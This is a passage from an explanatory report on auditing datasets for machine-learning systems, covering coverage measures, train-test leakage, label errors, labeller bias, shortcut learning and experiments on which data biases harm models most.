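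Dividing a dataset into finer bins tends to make its coverage look worse. Pal and colleagues analysed 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 bins. Adding sensor tilt and movement intensity gave 78, and a larger share of them had too few examples. A coverage percentage therefore means little without a description of the bins, and developers should choose the bins before they see the result.

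### Comparing the dataset with the road

A dataset can have examples in every bin and still have the wrong proportions. To measure how far off they are, auditors compare the dataset with a reference distribution from the intended environment. One common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *pᵢ* is the share of condition *i* on the road, *qᵢ* its share in the dataset and *mᵢ* the average of the two, then

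JSD = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Take the earlier city, where 30% of pedestrians are out at night, and a dataset with 5%:

| | Road (*p*) | Dataset (*q*) | Average (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Night | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 |

The first sum is 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.825) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.175) ≈ 0.067. The second, calculated the same way, is about 0.103, so the divergence is about 0.085.

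That divergence looks small for a dataset with a sixth of the night-time pedestrians it should have. If the dataset had no night images at all, the divergence would be only 0.17. If fog made up 1% of driving and the dataset had none, it would be 0.005. A single distance is useful for comparing two versions of a dataset or for ranking conditions by how far off they are, but it can't replace a list of empty bins.

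The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*), is more sensitive to gaps and becomes infinite if the dataset has no examples of a condition that occurs in use. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, keep it finite by treating each empty bin as if it held one example in a million, so the result depends partly on that choice. They combine it with Cramér's *V*, here the square root of Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*)²/*pᵢ*, and offer a scale from "excellent" to "fail" for each. The dataset with 5% at night is "poor" by Kullback-Leibler (0.32, with natural logarithms) and a "fail" by Cramér's *V* (0.55). The thresholds are rules of thumb, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge, and are not tied to any level of risk.

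They adopted these measures because the textbook method, the chi-squared test, did not work. It tests whether a difference could be due to chance, and with nearly two million rows, even trivial differences are statistically significant. The test rejected a variable whose distribution was almost perfectly uniform, as intended, with a Cramér's *V* of 0.0013.

The result is only as reliable as the reference. Stefani and colleagues prefer to base the reference on real-world data, then simulation, then an assumption based on physics, and finally expert judgement. In their example, they used judgement to assume that the relative altitude of two aircraft would follow a broad bell curve. The data filled about 90% of the altitude bins but bunched within 500 feet of zero, so it failed the Kullback-Leibler check. They concede that real encounters probably bunch near zero too, in which case the failure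 is partly due to the assumed curve. For a pedestrian detector, the reference might come from traffic counts, weather records and test vehicle logs, though logs from vehicles that mostly drove by day would reproduce the bias the auditor is looking for.

### When nobody recorded the conditions

Auditors can't count recordings by condition if the metadata are missing. Argoverse 2, a large public driving dataset from six American cities, doesn't include the weather or other conditions of its recordings. Auditors can sometimes reconstruct conditions from the timestamp and location, which give the height of the sun and, with weather archives, a rough idea of rain and fog. For the rest, a person or a model has to examine the images.

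Many developers now use vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. For *M4World* (2026), a system that generates driving videos, the developers had the model Qwen3-VL describe the weather and time of day in each training clip from its first frame. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, tested how well this works on 800 frames from northern Europe whose weather was already on record, 100 for each combination of weather and light. These are the shares that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL tagged correctly:

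| Weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

Two other models of similar or smaller size did even worse on light fog at night, with 4% and 5%. Larger models would probably do better, but an auditor would have to check that on the dataset being audited.

These errors can make an audit understate or overstate what a dataset covers. If a model overlooks light fog at night, the dataset appears to lack it, which might lead to an unnecessary filming trip. Overstating coverage is more dangerous because it hides a gap in the data. The model tagged 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow. At that rate, it would tag about 2,650 of 10,000 clear frames as snow, and the audit would report snow as covered even if the dataset had none. In 47 of the 53 cases the model also tagged snow on the road, so it may have counted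 lying snow as snowy weather. A prompt that asks separately about falling and lying snow might remove much of the error.

Other errors come from using a single image. *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a car in a tunnel, where no one could tell the weather from one frame. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), a model recognised every snowy road but mistook some rainy ones for clear. As a safeguard, people can check a random sample of frames under each tag, including "clear", and correct the counts. A few wrong tags matter more when a condition is rare, so for something like fog at night it is often worth having a person check every frame.

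### Leakage between training and test data

Test data can cover every required condition and still be useless because they repeat the training data, a problem developers call leakage. It happens easily with video. If developers assign frames to the training and test sets at random, two nearly identical frames a fraction of a second apart can end up in different sets.

*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of data leakage by creating it on purpose. The researchers trained an object detector on five driving sequences and tested it on two others, where its mean average precision was 0.486. They then replaced some of the training images with copies of test images. Copying a tenth of the test set raised the score to 0.595, and copying all of it raised it to 0.835, though the detector may not have performed any better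 on unfamiliar roads.

To find such copies, auditors can compute each image's perceptual hash, a short string of bits that describes its coarse pattern. Similar images get similar hashes, even after resizing or a slight change of colour. The auditors then count the bits that differ between a test image's hash and each training image's hash, and a common rule treats ten or fewer as a likely match.

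The rule fails when all the images look alike. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) applied a similar hash to chest X-rays, which show the same anatomy in nearly the same pose, and the hash flagged 93% of the test images as copies. The paper switched to comparing small greyscale versions of the images pixel by pixel, and found 432 test images with near-duplicates in the training part of a brain-scan collection. Night-time road images may need the same care because they are mostly black.

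Image comparison also misses a subtler leak, in which the car returns to the same street on another day. The images may differ in traffic, light and weather, but the buildings and lane markings are the same. Lilja and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, studied its effect on models that draw a map of the surrounding lanes, road edges and crossings from a car's sensors. In nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, 85% of the test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2 it was 42%. (Abbaspour and colleagues' finding that nuScenes has no documented evidence of independence was evidently more than a gap in the paperwork.)

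Lilja and colleagues divided both datasets again so that the training and test areas hardly overlapped, while keeping the mix of neighbourhoods similar. The scores of MapTRv2, one of the best models, fell sharply:

| Dataset | Original split | Separate areas |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 |

Models trained on the original split drew roads that no camera could see at that moment, which they could only have memorized. Using four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised mean average precision on the original split by up to 24.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by no more than 0.7 points when the test areas were separate from the training areas. Developers who relied on the original split would have concluded that the extra frames greatly improved the models.

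A later result makes it unlikely that the scores fell mainly because the new test areas were harder. The map model in *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which also uses aerial images, scored 84.4 on the original nuScenes split and 54.7 on separate areas. It scored about the same, 54.0, on the few samples in the original split that lay outside the training area.

Leakage can also make a model's driving look safer than it is. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) retested SparseDrive, a model that maps the road and plans the car's path. Its collision rate on nuScenes rose from 0.08% to 0.79% when the training and test areas no longer overlapped.

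Memorizing a street helps a pedestrian detector less than it helps a mapping model, because people move. *MapLightning* (2026) therefore tests mapping on separate areas but keeps the original split for object detection. The detector could still memorize that a particular litter bin is not a person, so separate areas are safer, and all frames from one recording should stay on the same side of the split. How strict the separation must be depends on where the developer claims the system will work. A shuttle that will only drive one route can fairly be trained and tested on that route, provided the training and test recordings come from different days. A taxi firm that plans to expand to new cities needs test data from a city that is not in the training data.

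### Proving properties of a dataset

Ordinary scripts can do all the counting described so far, but scripts contain mistakes. *Don't Blame the Model, Verify the Data* (Park, Geißler and colleagues, September 2026) is the first large study of a more formal approach, which uses an SMT solver. This is a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true at once. The user writes the dataset as one set of statements and the requirement as another, and the solver returns yes, no or "unknown".

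They checked four properties:

- Every value of a feature lies in the standard range that developers rescaled it to.
- Every value of an unprocessed feature lies within stated limits, such as a plausible age.
- Every class has at least a minimum share of the records.
- No large gap exists in the values of a feature, meaning that no point is further than a set distance from every record.

The data were two public tables, German Credit, with 1,000 records, and Bank Marketing, with 45,211. Park and colleagues ran the solver Z3 on a laptop and stopped it after ten minutes. How they wrote the requirement made an enormous difference. The original formulas used general statements about all records, or functions that called themselves repeatedly. The fastest version simply wrote out the condition for each record in turn. On German Credit, it cut the class-balance check from 103 seconds to 0.05. On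 Bank Marketing, the results were:

| Property | Original formula | Fastest version, 40,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled range | 500 seconds for 40,000 records | 13 seconds |
| Stated limits | Over ten minutes for 20,000 records | 13 seconds |
| Class balance | Over ten minutes for 10,000 records | 0.4 seconds |

The search for gaps was the hardest because it has to consider every possible point between the records as well as the records themselves. Its running time was erratic. With the original formula, the solver took 0.6 seconds for 500 records, 586 seconds for 600 and 251 seconds for 700, the most it could handle. Rewriting the distance without a square root raised the limit to 10,000 records, and giving the solver only the relevant column raised it to 40,000. The method worked for one feature at a time, so it still cannot find gaps in combinations of conditions, which matter most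 for a road dataset.

A solver seems unnecessary for these properties. A script can count classes in a fraction of a second, and it can find gaps in a single feature by sorting the values and checking the largest difference between neighbours. Using a solver does mean writing the requirement as a precise formula that a reviewer can read and rerun, which may be worthwhile for more complicated rules. But the solver treats every entry in the table as correct, so if a tagging model has labelled clear frames as snow, the solver can wrongly conclude that the dataset contains enough snow.

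## Finding wrong labels and misleading shortcuts

A count of the night-time pedestrians in a dataset includes only the people labellers marked. If labellers missed half of the pedestrians in dark clothes, the dataset can still pass every coverage check. Auditors therefore need ways to check labels without already knowing the right answers. They must also look for shortcuts, which no count of conditions will reveal.

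### Agreement between labellers

The usual first check is to give two people the same images and compare their labels. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each said "pedestrian" at random for one box in twenty would still agree on about 90% of the boxes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of items on which the labellers agreed, and *pₑ* is the share expected if each labeller kept the same proportion of "yes" answers but gave them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

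Suppose two labellers examine the same 1,000 boxes, of which 100 contain a pedestrian. Each correctly marks 80 of these and no other boxes. They might each miss 20 pedestrians at random, or they might both miss the same 20, who are wearing dark clothes.

| | Random slips | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark a pedestrian | 64 | 80 |
| Only one does | 32 | 0 |
| Neither does | 904 | 920 |
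| Raw agreement | 96.8% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Real pedestrians that neither marks | 4 | 20 |

The labellers with the perfect kappa produced the worse dataset. Keeping every box that either labeller marked would miss only 4 pedestrians in the first case, but 20 in the second. A low kappa is a useful warning of vague instructions or difficult images. Labellers with a high kappa are consistent, but they can make the same mistakes if they share a prejudice, took the same training course or used the same badly adjusted screen.

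Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of errors. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied photographs of the retina, which doctors grade on a five-point scale for damage caused by diabetes. They used a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement counts more the further apart the two grades are. Three retina specialists agreed closely with the final reference grades, scoring between 0.82 and 0.91, but each missed between 18% and 26% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, while raising false alarms for only about 1% of the other images.

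### Majority votes and adjudication

Those reference grades came from adjudication, in which labellers who disagree discuss the case until they reach a joint answer. The three specialists first graded 1,958 photographs independently, then reviewed every photograph on which they had disagreed. A majority vote of their first grades would have missed 11.9% of the cases they judged to be moderate or worse disease after discussion. If only one specialist notices a tiny lesion, a vote discards the observation, but in a discussion that specialist can point it out to the others.

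Hawkins and colleagues cite the study by Krause and colleagues, in which the same model made 30% fewer errors, in relative terms, when adjudicated labels replaced the majority votes of the same specialists. Krause and colleagues used adjudicated labels for the final test and for the 3,737 photographs on which they tuned the model's settings, but not for the 1.6 million training photographs. Since the model was the same, the drop presumably came from the test labels rather than from better training labels, because some of the model's correct answers had counted as errors when compared with the majority vote.

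Wrong test labels can also hide improvements in a model. When Krause and colleagues gave the model sharper images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when scored against adjudicated grades, but by less than 1% when scored against majority votes. A developer with only the majority votes might have kept the blurrier images. If a developer can afford to adjudicate only a few thousand images, there is a strong case for choosing the test images.

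The specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on. If all three missed the same lesion, the error went into the reference grades uncorrected, just as people in dark clothes stayed unlabelled when both labellers missed them.

### Confident learning

Nobody can have three specialists review each of a million images, so auditors need a way to choose which labels to check. One widely used method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang assembled from several older ideas (*Confident Learning*, 2019). It compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not see that label in training, because a model that did might simply have memorised the wrong label. To get these predictions, they split the data into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction.

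The next step is to set a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives that class across the examples labelled with it. Suppose a model sorts small image crops into "pedestrian" and "background", with thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95. A crop labelled "background" with a pedestrian probability of 0.75 exceeds the pedestrian threshold and becomes a suspected error. One with a pedestrian probability of 0.60 reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count as too uncertain. Separate thresholds compensate for a model that tends to give higher probabilities to one class than another.

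The counts form a matrix, shown here with invented numbers:

| Given label | Probably pedestrian | Probably background |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (1,000 crops) | 720 | 30 |
| Background (9,000 crops) | 90 | 5,910 |

The 30 and the 90 are the suspected errors. The method scales each row up to its full size to estimate the total, including errors among the uncertain crops. That gives 30 × 1,000/750 = 40 and 90 × 9,000/6,000 = 135, for an estimated total of 175 wrong labels in 10,000. People then review the suspected errors, starting with those where the model scores another label furthest above the assigned one.

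In 2021 this method showed how common errors were in the test sets that researchers used to compare models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten of them and had five paid online workers review each suspect. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. These are five of the ten:

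| Test set | Suspects reviewed | Confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500, a sample | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average over all ten was 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody reviewed the labels that the method had not flagged. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the systematic errors. On the wrongly labelled images, they scored better against the original labels and worse against the corrected ones, so a developer who trusts a faulty test set may choose the wrong model.

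On average, the reviewers confirmed only 51% of the suspected errors. One false alarm was a photograph, correctly labelled "airliner" or similar, that showed an unusual view of the runway from inside the cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise found that the errors flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognised. Deleting suspected errors from a road dataset without review would therefore be risky, because it could remove unusual but correct examples, such as a pedestrian carrying a ladder, which are often the ones developers worked hardest to collect.

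For an audit of bias, the more serious weakness is an assumption about how errors arise:

P(given label | true class, image) = P(given label | true class)

The assumption is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on what the object is, not on anything else in the image. This is reasonable for a leopard, which labellers are more likely to mistake for a jaguar than for a bathtub. Label bias violates the assumption by definition, since labellers overlook pedestrians in black more often than those in white. If they overlook 60% of the people in black, most crops of such people are labelled "background", and a model trained on them will tend to predict "background" for the rest. Its predictions then match the wrong labels, so those labels aren't flagged. Some of the 40% with correct labels may even be flagged as suspected errors.

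Finding this kind of error requires evidence that does not share the labellers' weakness. Hawkins and colleagues recommend varied data sources for this reason. In their example, an earthquake detector uses several sensors in different places, so that a drifting sensor stands out. Similarly, a thermal camera mounted beside the ordinary one could reveal people whom labellers miss in the dark. Auditors can also take a random sample from each condition, including images that no method has flagged, and have a different team label it from scratch.

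### Pedestrians without a box

An overlooked pedestrian in an object detection dataset has no label to review, so someone first has to suggest where a box might be missing. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) measured how well software can do this for pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used German driving dataset. They first built a more reliable set of labels for 1,497 images. Several people searched each image for unmarked humans. Then 11 people judged whether each box held a real human, and 11 judged what that person was doing, because KITTI labels cyclists and seated people separately. The researchers multiplied the two shares of "yes" answers to get a probability that the box held a pedestrian. The checking took about two minutes of paid work per box.

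The original dataset had 896 pedestrian boxes in these images. Penquitt and colleagues found 228 more pedestrians with no box and 156 whose box was badly misplaced. These counts cover people at least 25 pixels tall whom the checkers judged more likely than not to be pedestrians, outside the areas that KITTI's makers had marked as unlabelled. The number of pedestrians without boxes falls to 42 if only tall, unmistakable people are counted, and rises to 683 if everyone in every area is counted. A labelling requirement therefore has to state the size of the smallest pedestrian that labellers must mark, or nobody can calculate an error rate. Of the 228 pedestrians without boxes, 137 were less than 40 pixels tall. Many were probably far away, where a fast car most needs to detect them.

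To find such gaps automatically, software runs a trained detector on each image, scores the predicted boxes that match no label, and passes the most suspicious to human checkers. This was quicker than redrawing all the boxes by hand, but it found only some of the errors. In one comparison, the detector YOLOX proposed 186 of 330 missing or misplaced boxes, and Cascade R-CNN proposed 260. With no minimum height, up to 66% of the errors went unnoticed. The scoring step can't recover a box that the detector never proposed, so the method is weakest for the people whom detectors most often miss. Human review also introduced several hundred new errors when Penquitt and colleagues replaced the two questions with a single "Is it a pedestrian?"

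*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains an error detector on labels that the researchers deliberately made wrong. They acknowledge that simulated errors do not cover every kind of real one. Some car makers search for errors continuously. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which a production system flags suspected mistakes and sends them back for relabelling. If both the labellers and the car's model miss a pedestrian, the system will not flag the error unless something else, such as the driver braking suddenly, draws attention to the scene.

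### Slanted labels in text moderation

No instrument can check whether a message is offensive the way a thermal camera can check whether a person was standing in the dark. Offensiveness depends on who is writing to whom, which labellers often don't know. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews how this has affected hate-speech datasets. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English, the variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive.

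Sap and colleagues also traced part of the problem to the labelling in an experiment. When they told labellers the likely dialect of a tweet, the labellers became significantly less likely to call it offensive. This shows that the original labels partly reflected missing context, though it does not prove that the new labels were right. In a 2022 study, labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A team of such labellers could still have an excellent kappa. Sabadin and colleagues therefore want datasets to record who the labellers were, how they relate to the community concerned and how they resolved disagreements.

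Testing a trained model on pairs of messages that use the same word for different purposes can expose its bias. HateCheck, a public set of such tests, includes slurs that members of a group have reclaimed and use in solidarity. The first four models tested on it in 2021 classified only about 18% to 40% of these harmless messages correctly, but they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but very few reclaimed slurs. If so, the models have learned to use the slur itself as a shortcut for identifying hatred.

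They ran similar tests on newer "guard models", the safety classifiers that screen requests to a language model. The harmless messages in the table resemble hate speech on the surface, and the hateful ones contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The Hindi is written in Latin letters.

| Guard model | Harmless English flagged | Hateful English missed | Harmless Hindi flagged | Hateful Hindi missed |
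|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 20% | 77% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% | 57% | 40% |

These guard models apply a broad safety policy to requests and were not built to moderate hate speech, so the error rates do not describe their normal use. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds competing systems. A test of behaviour can't show which labels caused the errors, but machine translation is a plausible source, because much of the multilingual training data for both models was machine-translated from English safety data. Translation copies any slant in the English labels into the other languages and supplies few examples of how their speakers write.

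Bias can enter a language model's data at other stages too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that the filters used to clean a model's initial training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. A filter trained on biased labels would therefore leave gaps in the next model's training data where it wrongly flagged text. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) examined reward models, which developers train on human preferences and then use to score a language model's answers during training. The reward models' accuracy in predicting those preferences was about 4% lower on average for texts in African American English than for texts in the English typical of white Americans. Mire and colleagues point to unrepresentative sampling of preferences as a source of such biases.

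### Testing for shortcuts in medical images

A model can learn a shortcut even when the labels are correct. The pneumonia network described earlier raised its score by recognising the hospital. Scanners can reveal the hospital because each type of machine processes images differently. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a data requirement that every X-ray be representative of the machine types used in British hospitals, which would exclude processing marks found only abroad. A model could still use the permitted machine types as a shortcut if, say, one type were used mainly in emergency departments, where the patients are sicker.

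A camera can mislead both the labellers and the model. Krause and colleagues found that dust and lens faults, which recur across images, could look like the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark early eye disease. If graders at one clinic mistake a speck for a lesion, they give its patients wrong labels, and the model can learn to predict those labels from the speck.

An auditor can look for this kind of shortcut before anyone builds the diagnostic model, by training a separate model to predict each image's source. In the pneumonia study, most small regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital. A recognisable source helps a diagnostic model only if the disease is more common in one source than another. For two hospitals, let *a* be the share of sick patients who come from the hospital with more disease, and *b* the share of healthy patients who come from it. A rule that ranks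 patients by hospital alone then scores

AUC = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

In the experiment that deliberately varied the pneumonia rates, equal rates of 5% give *a* = *b* and an AUC of 0.5, so knowing the hospital does not help predict pneumonia. With rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.47, so the hospital alone predicts pneumonia with an AUC of 0.76. An auditor can calculate this using only the label counts. The test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular model uses it. It also requires a record of the source, so it will miss a difference between two scanners if nobody recorded which one took each image.

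Testing a model on external data shows whether it performs as well at a new hospital. The pneumonia model did worse in Indiana, but hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they label disease, so a drop in performance does not by itself prove that the model used a shortcut. Scoring each training hospital's patients separately, as Zech and colleagues also did, is a more specific test for shortcuts and needs no new data.

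Neither test detects a cue that works everywhere. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. A model that relies on the tube will do well at any hospital that treats patients this way, but fail on patients who haven't been treated yet.

Masking tests a model's reliance on one part of the image. If testers black out the lungs and a pneumonia model still scores well above 0.5, it must be using something else. Testing an existing model this way shows what that model relies on, although it may behave oddly if its training images had no black patches. Training a new model on masked images shows which cues any model could learn from the dataset. A mask that follows the lungs' outline still reveals their size and shape, which may be real signs of disease, so a plain rectangle is often safer.

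A model that falls to 0.5 can still be relying on a shortcut. Masking the chest hides the drain along with the lung, so a model that relied entirely on drains would also fall to 0.5. Testers must also know which region should matter before they can mask it. For a pedestrian detector, testers can digitally remove a person from a street scene and fill in the background. If the detector still draws a box there, it is responding to the surroundings, perhaps the stripes of a crossing, and may miss people who cross elsewhere.

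### Searching for subgroups that nobody listed

The tests so far require someone to name a possible source of bias in advance, such as a hospital, a region or a dialect. Automatic subgroup discovery looks for failures without that starting point. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers, and images that the network treats as similar get similar lists. The software groups the test images by these lists and calculates the error rate in each group. People then inspect the worst groups and try to work out what their images have in common.

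Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 800 of whom have a chest drain. A model misses 5% of those with a drain and 40% of those without, or 12% overall. Nobody recorded which patients had drains, so an ordinary subgroup test can't compare the two rates. If the software places many of the patients without drains in one group, that group's high miss rate stands out, and a radiologist looking through the images may notice that the patients have no drains.

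The search also produces false alarms, because the worst of many groups will look bad by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this for comparisons between languages, and the same arithmetic applies here. With 20 groups of 100 cases each and a true error rate of 10% in every group, the observed error rates of the best and worst groups differ by 11.1 percentage points on average. With 800 cases per group, the difference is still 4 points. In their simulations, about 200 cases per group gave an 80% chance of detecting one group whose true error rate was 10 points higher than the rest. The risk of a false alarm is greater when software finds the groups, because it may have defined them using the same errors that make them look bad. A suspected subgroup therefore needs a clear description and a second test on new cases that match that description.

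Discovery can also miss real failures. If the network has not learned to distinguish patients with drains from those without, it may scatter the patients with drains across many groups, and no group will stand out. A condition missing from the test data cannot form a group, and wrong test labels hide failures here as they do in ordinary testing.

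## Experiments on which data biases do the most damage

A single audit may find too few night images, labels that omit people in dark clothes, and X-rays that reveal which hospital took them. Developers who can't fix everything at once need to know which defect does the most harm. They can rarely tell from a finished model, because real datasets usually contain several biases. Researchers therefore deliberately add a bias to the training data. They remove part of a group or falsify some of its labels, leave the test data unchanged, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the original data. If the difference is larger than the normal variation between training runs, the added bias caused it.

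### Removing a group or mislabelling it

Ceccon and colleagues compared the two kinds of damage in eight settings, each a dataset paired with a sensitive attribute. Six settings used tables of personal records, and two used medical images. In some runs they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative, so that, for example, a sick woman was recorded as healthy. They repeated every run ten times, and no model received the sensitive attribute as an input.

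The main measure is the gap between the two groups in true positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate. The table shows the average gaps for logistic regression on the records and neural networks on the images. The last column gives the AUC of a separate model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other features, which measures how strongly those features act as proxies for it.

| Setting | No added bias | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy AUC |
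|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rate, by race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
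| Skin photographs, by skin tone | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two settings, income by sex and the X-rays. Flipping 20% of the group's positive labels widened it significantly in four settings, and flipping all of them did so in six. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overemphasises under-representation in training data and that label bias matters more.

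The gap is a poor guide to safety, however, because it depends on the true positive rates of both groups. On the X-rays, the rate for women was 0.44 without added bias, 0.39 after the removal of all women, and 0.40 after the 20% flip, so the two biases were about equally harmful to sick women. The gap was wider after the flip mainly because the rate for men happened to be higher. The problem is more extreme in the reoffending data, where the positive label means that a person did not reoffend. Flipping all of these labels for African-American defendants left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.15, but the true positive rate fell from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants and from 0.68 to 0.07 for African-American defendants.

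Removing a group from the training data sometimes appeared to help it. When the income model trained only on married people, its true positive rate for unmarried high earners rose from 0.29 to 0.37. In these data, 45% of married people have a high income, compared with 7% of unmarried people, so the model probably learned to predict high incomes more often, which would also produce more false positives.

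Ceccon and colleagues then combined the two biases. When they flipped 20% of a group's positive labels, leaving the group out entirely produced a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight settings. Most of these differences are well within the variation between runs, and on the X-rays, results for women were still slightly better when the training data included them. The result is a good reason to check labels before adding more examples of a group, but weak support for leaving the group out.

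Label bias also does substantial harm in other experiments on images. In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025), raising label bias from 20% to 40% increased the equal-opportunity gap from 0.088 to 0.291 under ordinary training on face photographs. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that, for models that outline structures in medical images, training on biased labels widened the gap between age groups by 66%, while balancing the number of difficult cases left it unchanged.

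### Why proxies make wrong labels worse

In the table, the two settings with the weakest proxies, reoffending and employment, are also the two in which flipping every label did not widen the gap significantly. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain the connection with the law of total probability:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) *p*(*a* | *x*), summed over the groups *a*

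Here *x* is the image and *y* is the label. The second factor is the probability that the image comes from a member of group *a*. If the image reveals the group, this factor is close to 1 for that group and close to 0 for the rest, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image doesn't reveal the group, the model has to apply one averaged rule to everyone, and the correct labels of the other groups reduce the effect of the label errors.

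Suppose labellers mark 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy. Among patients who look a certain way, 20% belong to that group, and 60% are really sick, whatever their group. A model that cannot recognise the group learns a probability of sickness of 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 57% for all of these patients. A model that can recognise it learns 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% for the group's patients. With a threshold of 50%, only the second model misses the group's sick patients.

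Jones and Glocker tested the idea by mislabelling 25% of one group's positive cases in eleven combinations of medical image dataset and attribute. The AUC for predicting the group ranged from 0.64, for sex in photographs of the retina, to 0.99, for sex in chest X-rays. They found no significant loss of accuracy in any combination with an AUC below 0.9. Above that, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as the AUC rose.

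The size of the group matters too, as Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, found with mammograms. Their model classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. Within one group at a time, they relabelled as "not dense" 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. The groups were three makes of machine, which a network could tell apart perfectly, and a randomly chosen third of the images, which it could not recognise at all. They set the model's decision threshold to give 10% false alarms on validation data, first with correct labels and then with labels containing the same errors. The table gives the true positive rate within the mislabelled group:

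| Mislabelled group | Share of images | Before mislabelling | After, correct validation labels | After, biased validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

With correct validation labels, the errors badly harmed the two small, recognisable groups and barely affected the random third. The Hologic result shows a different danger, which comes from errors in the validation labels. When dense tissue is labelled "not dense" in the validation data, each correct detection counts as a false alarm, so developers raise the threshold until the model misses many real cases. Correcting the validation labels avoided most of that harm without changing the training data. The labels worth correcting first therefore include those used to set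 the threshold, as well as the test labels.

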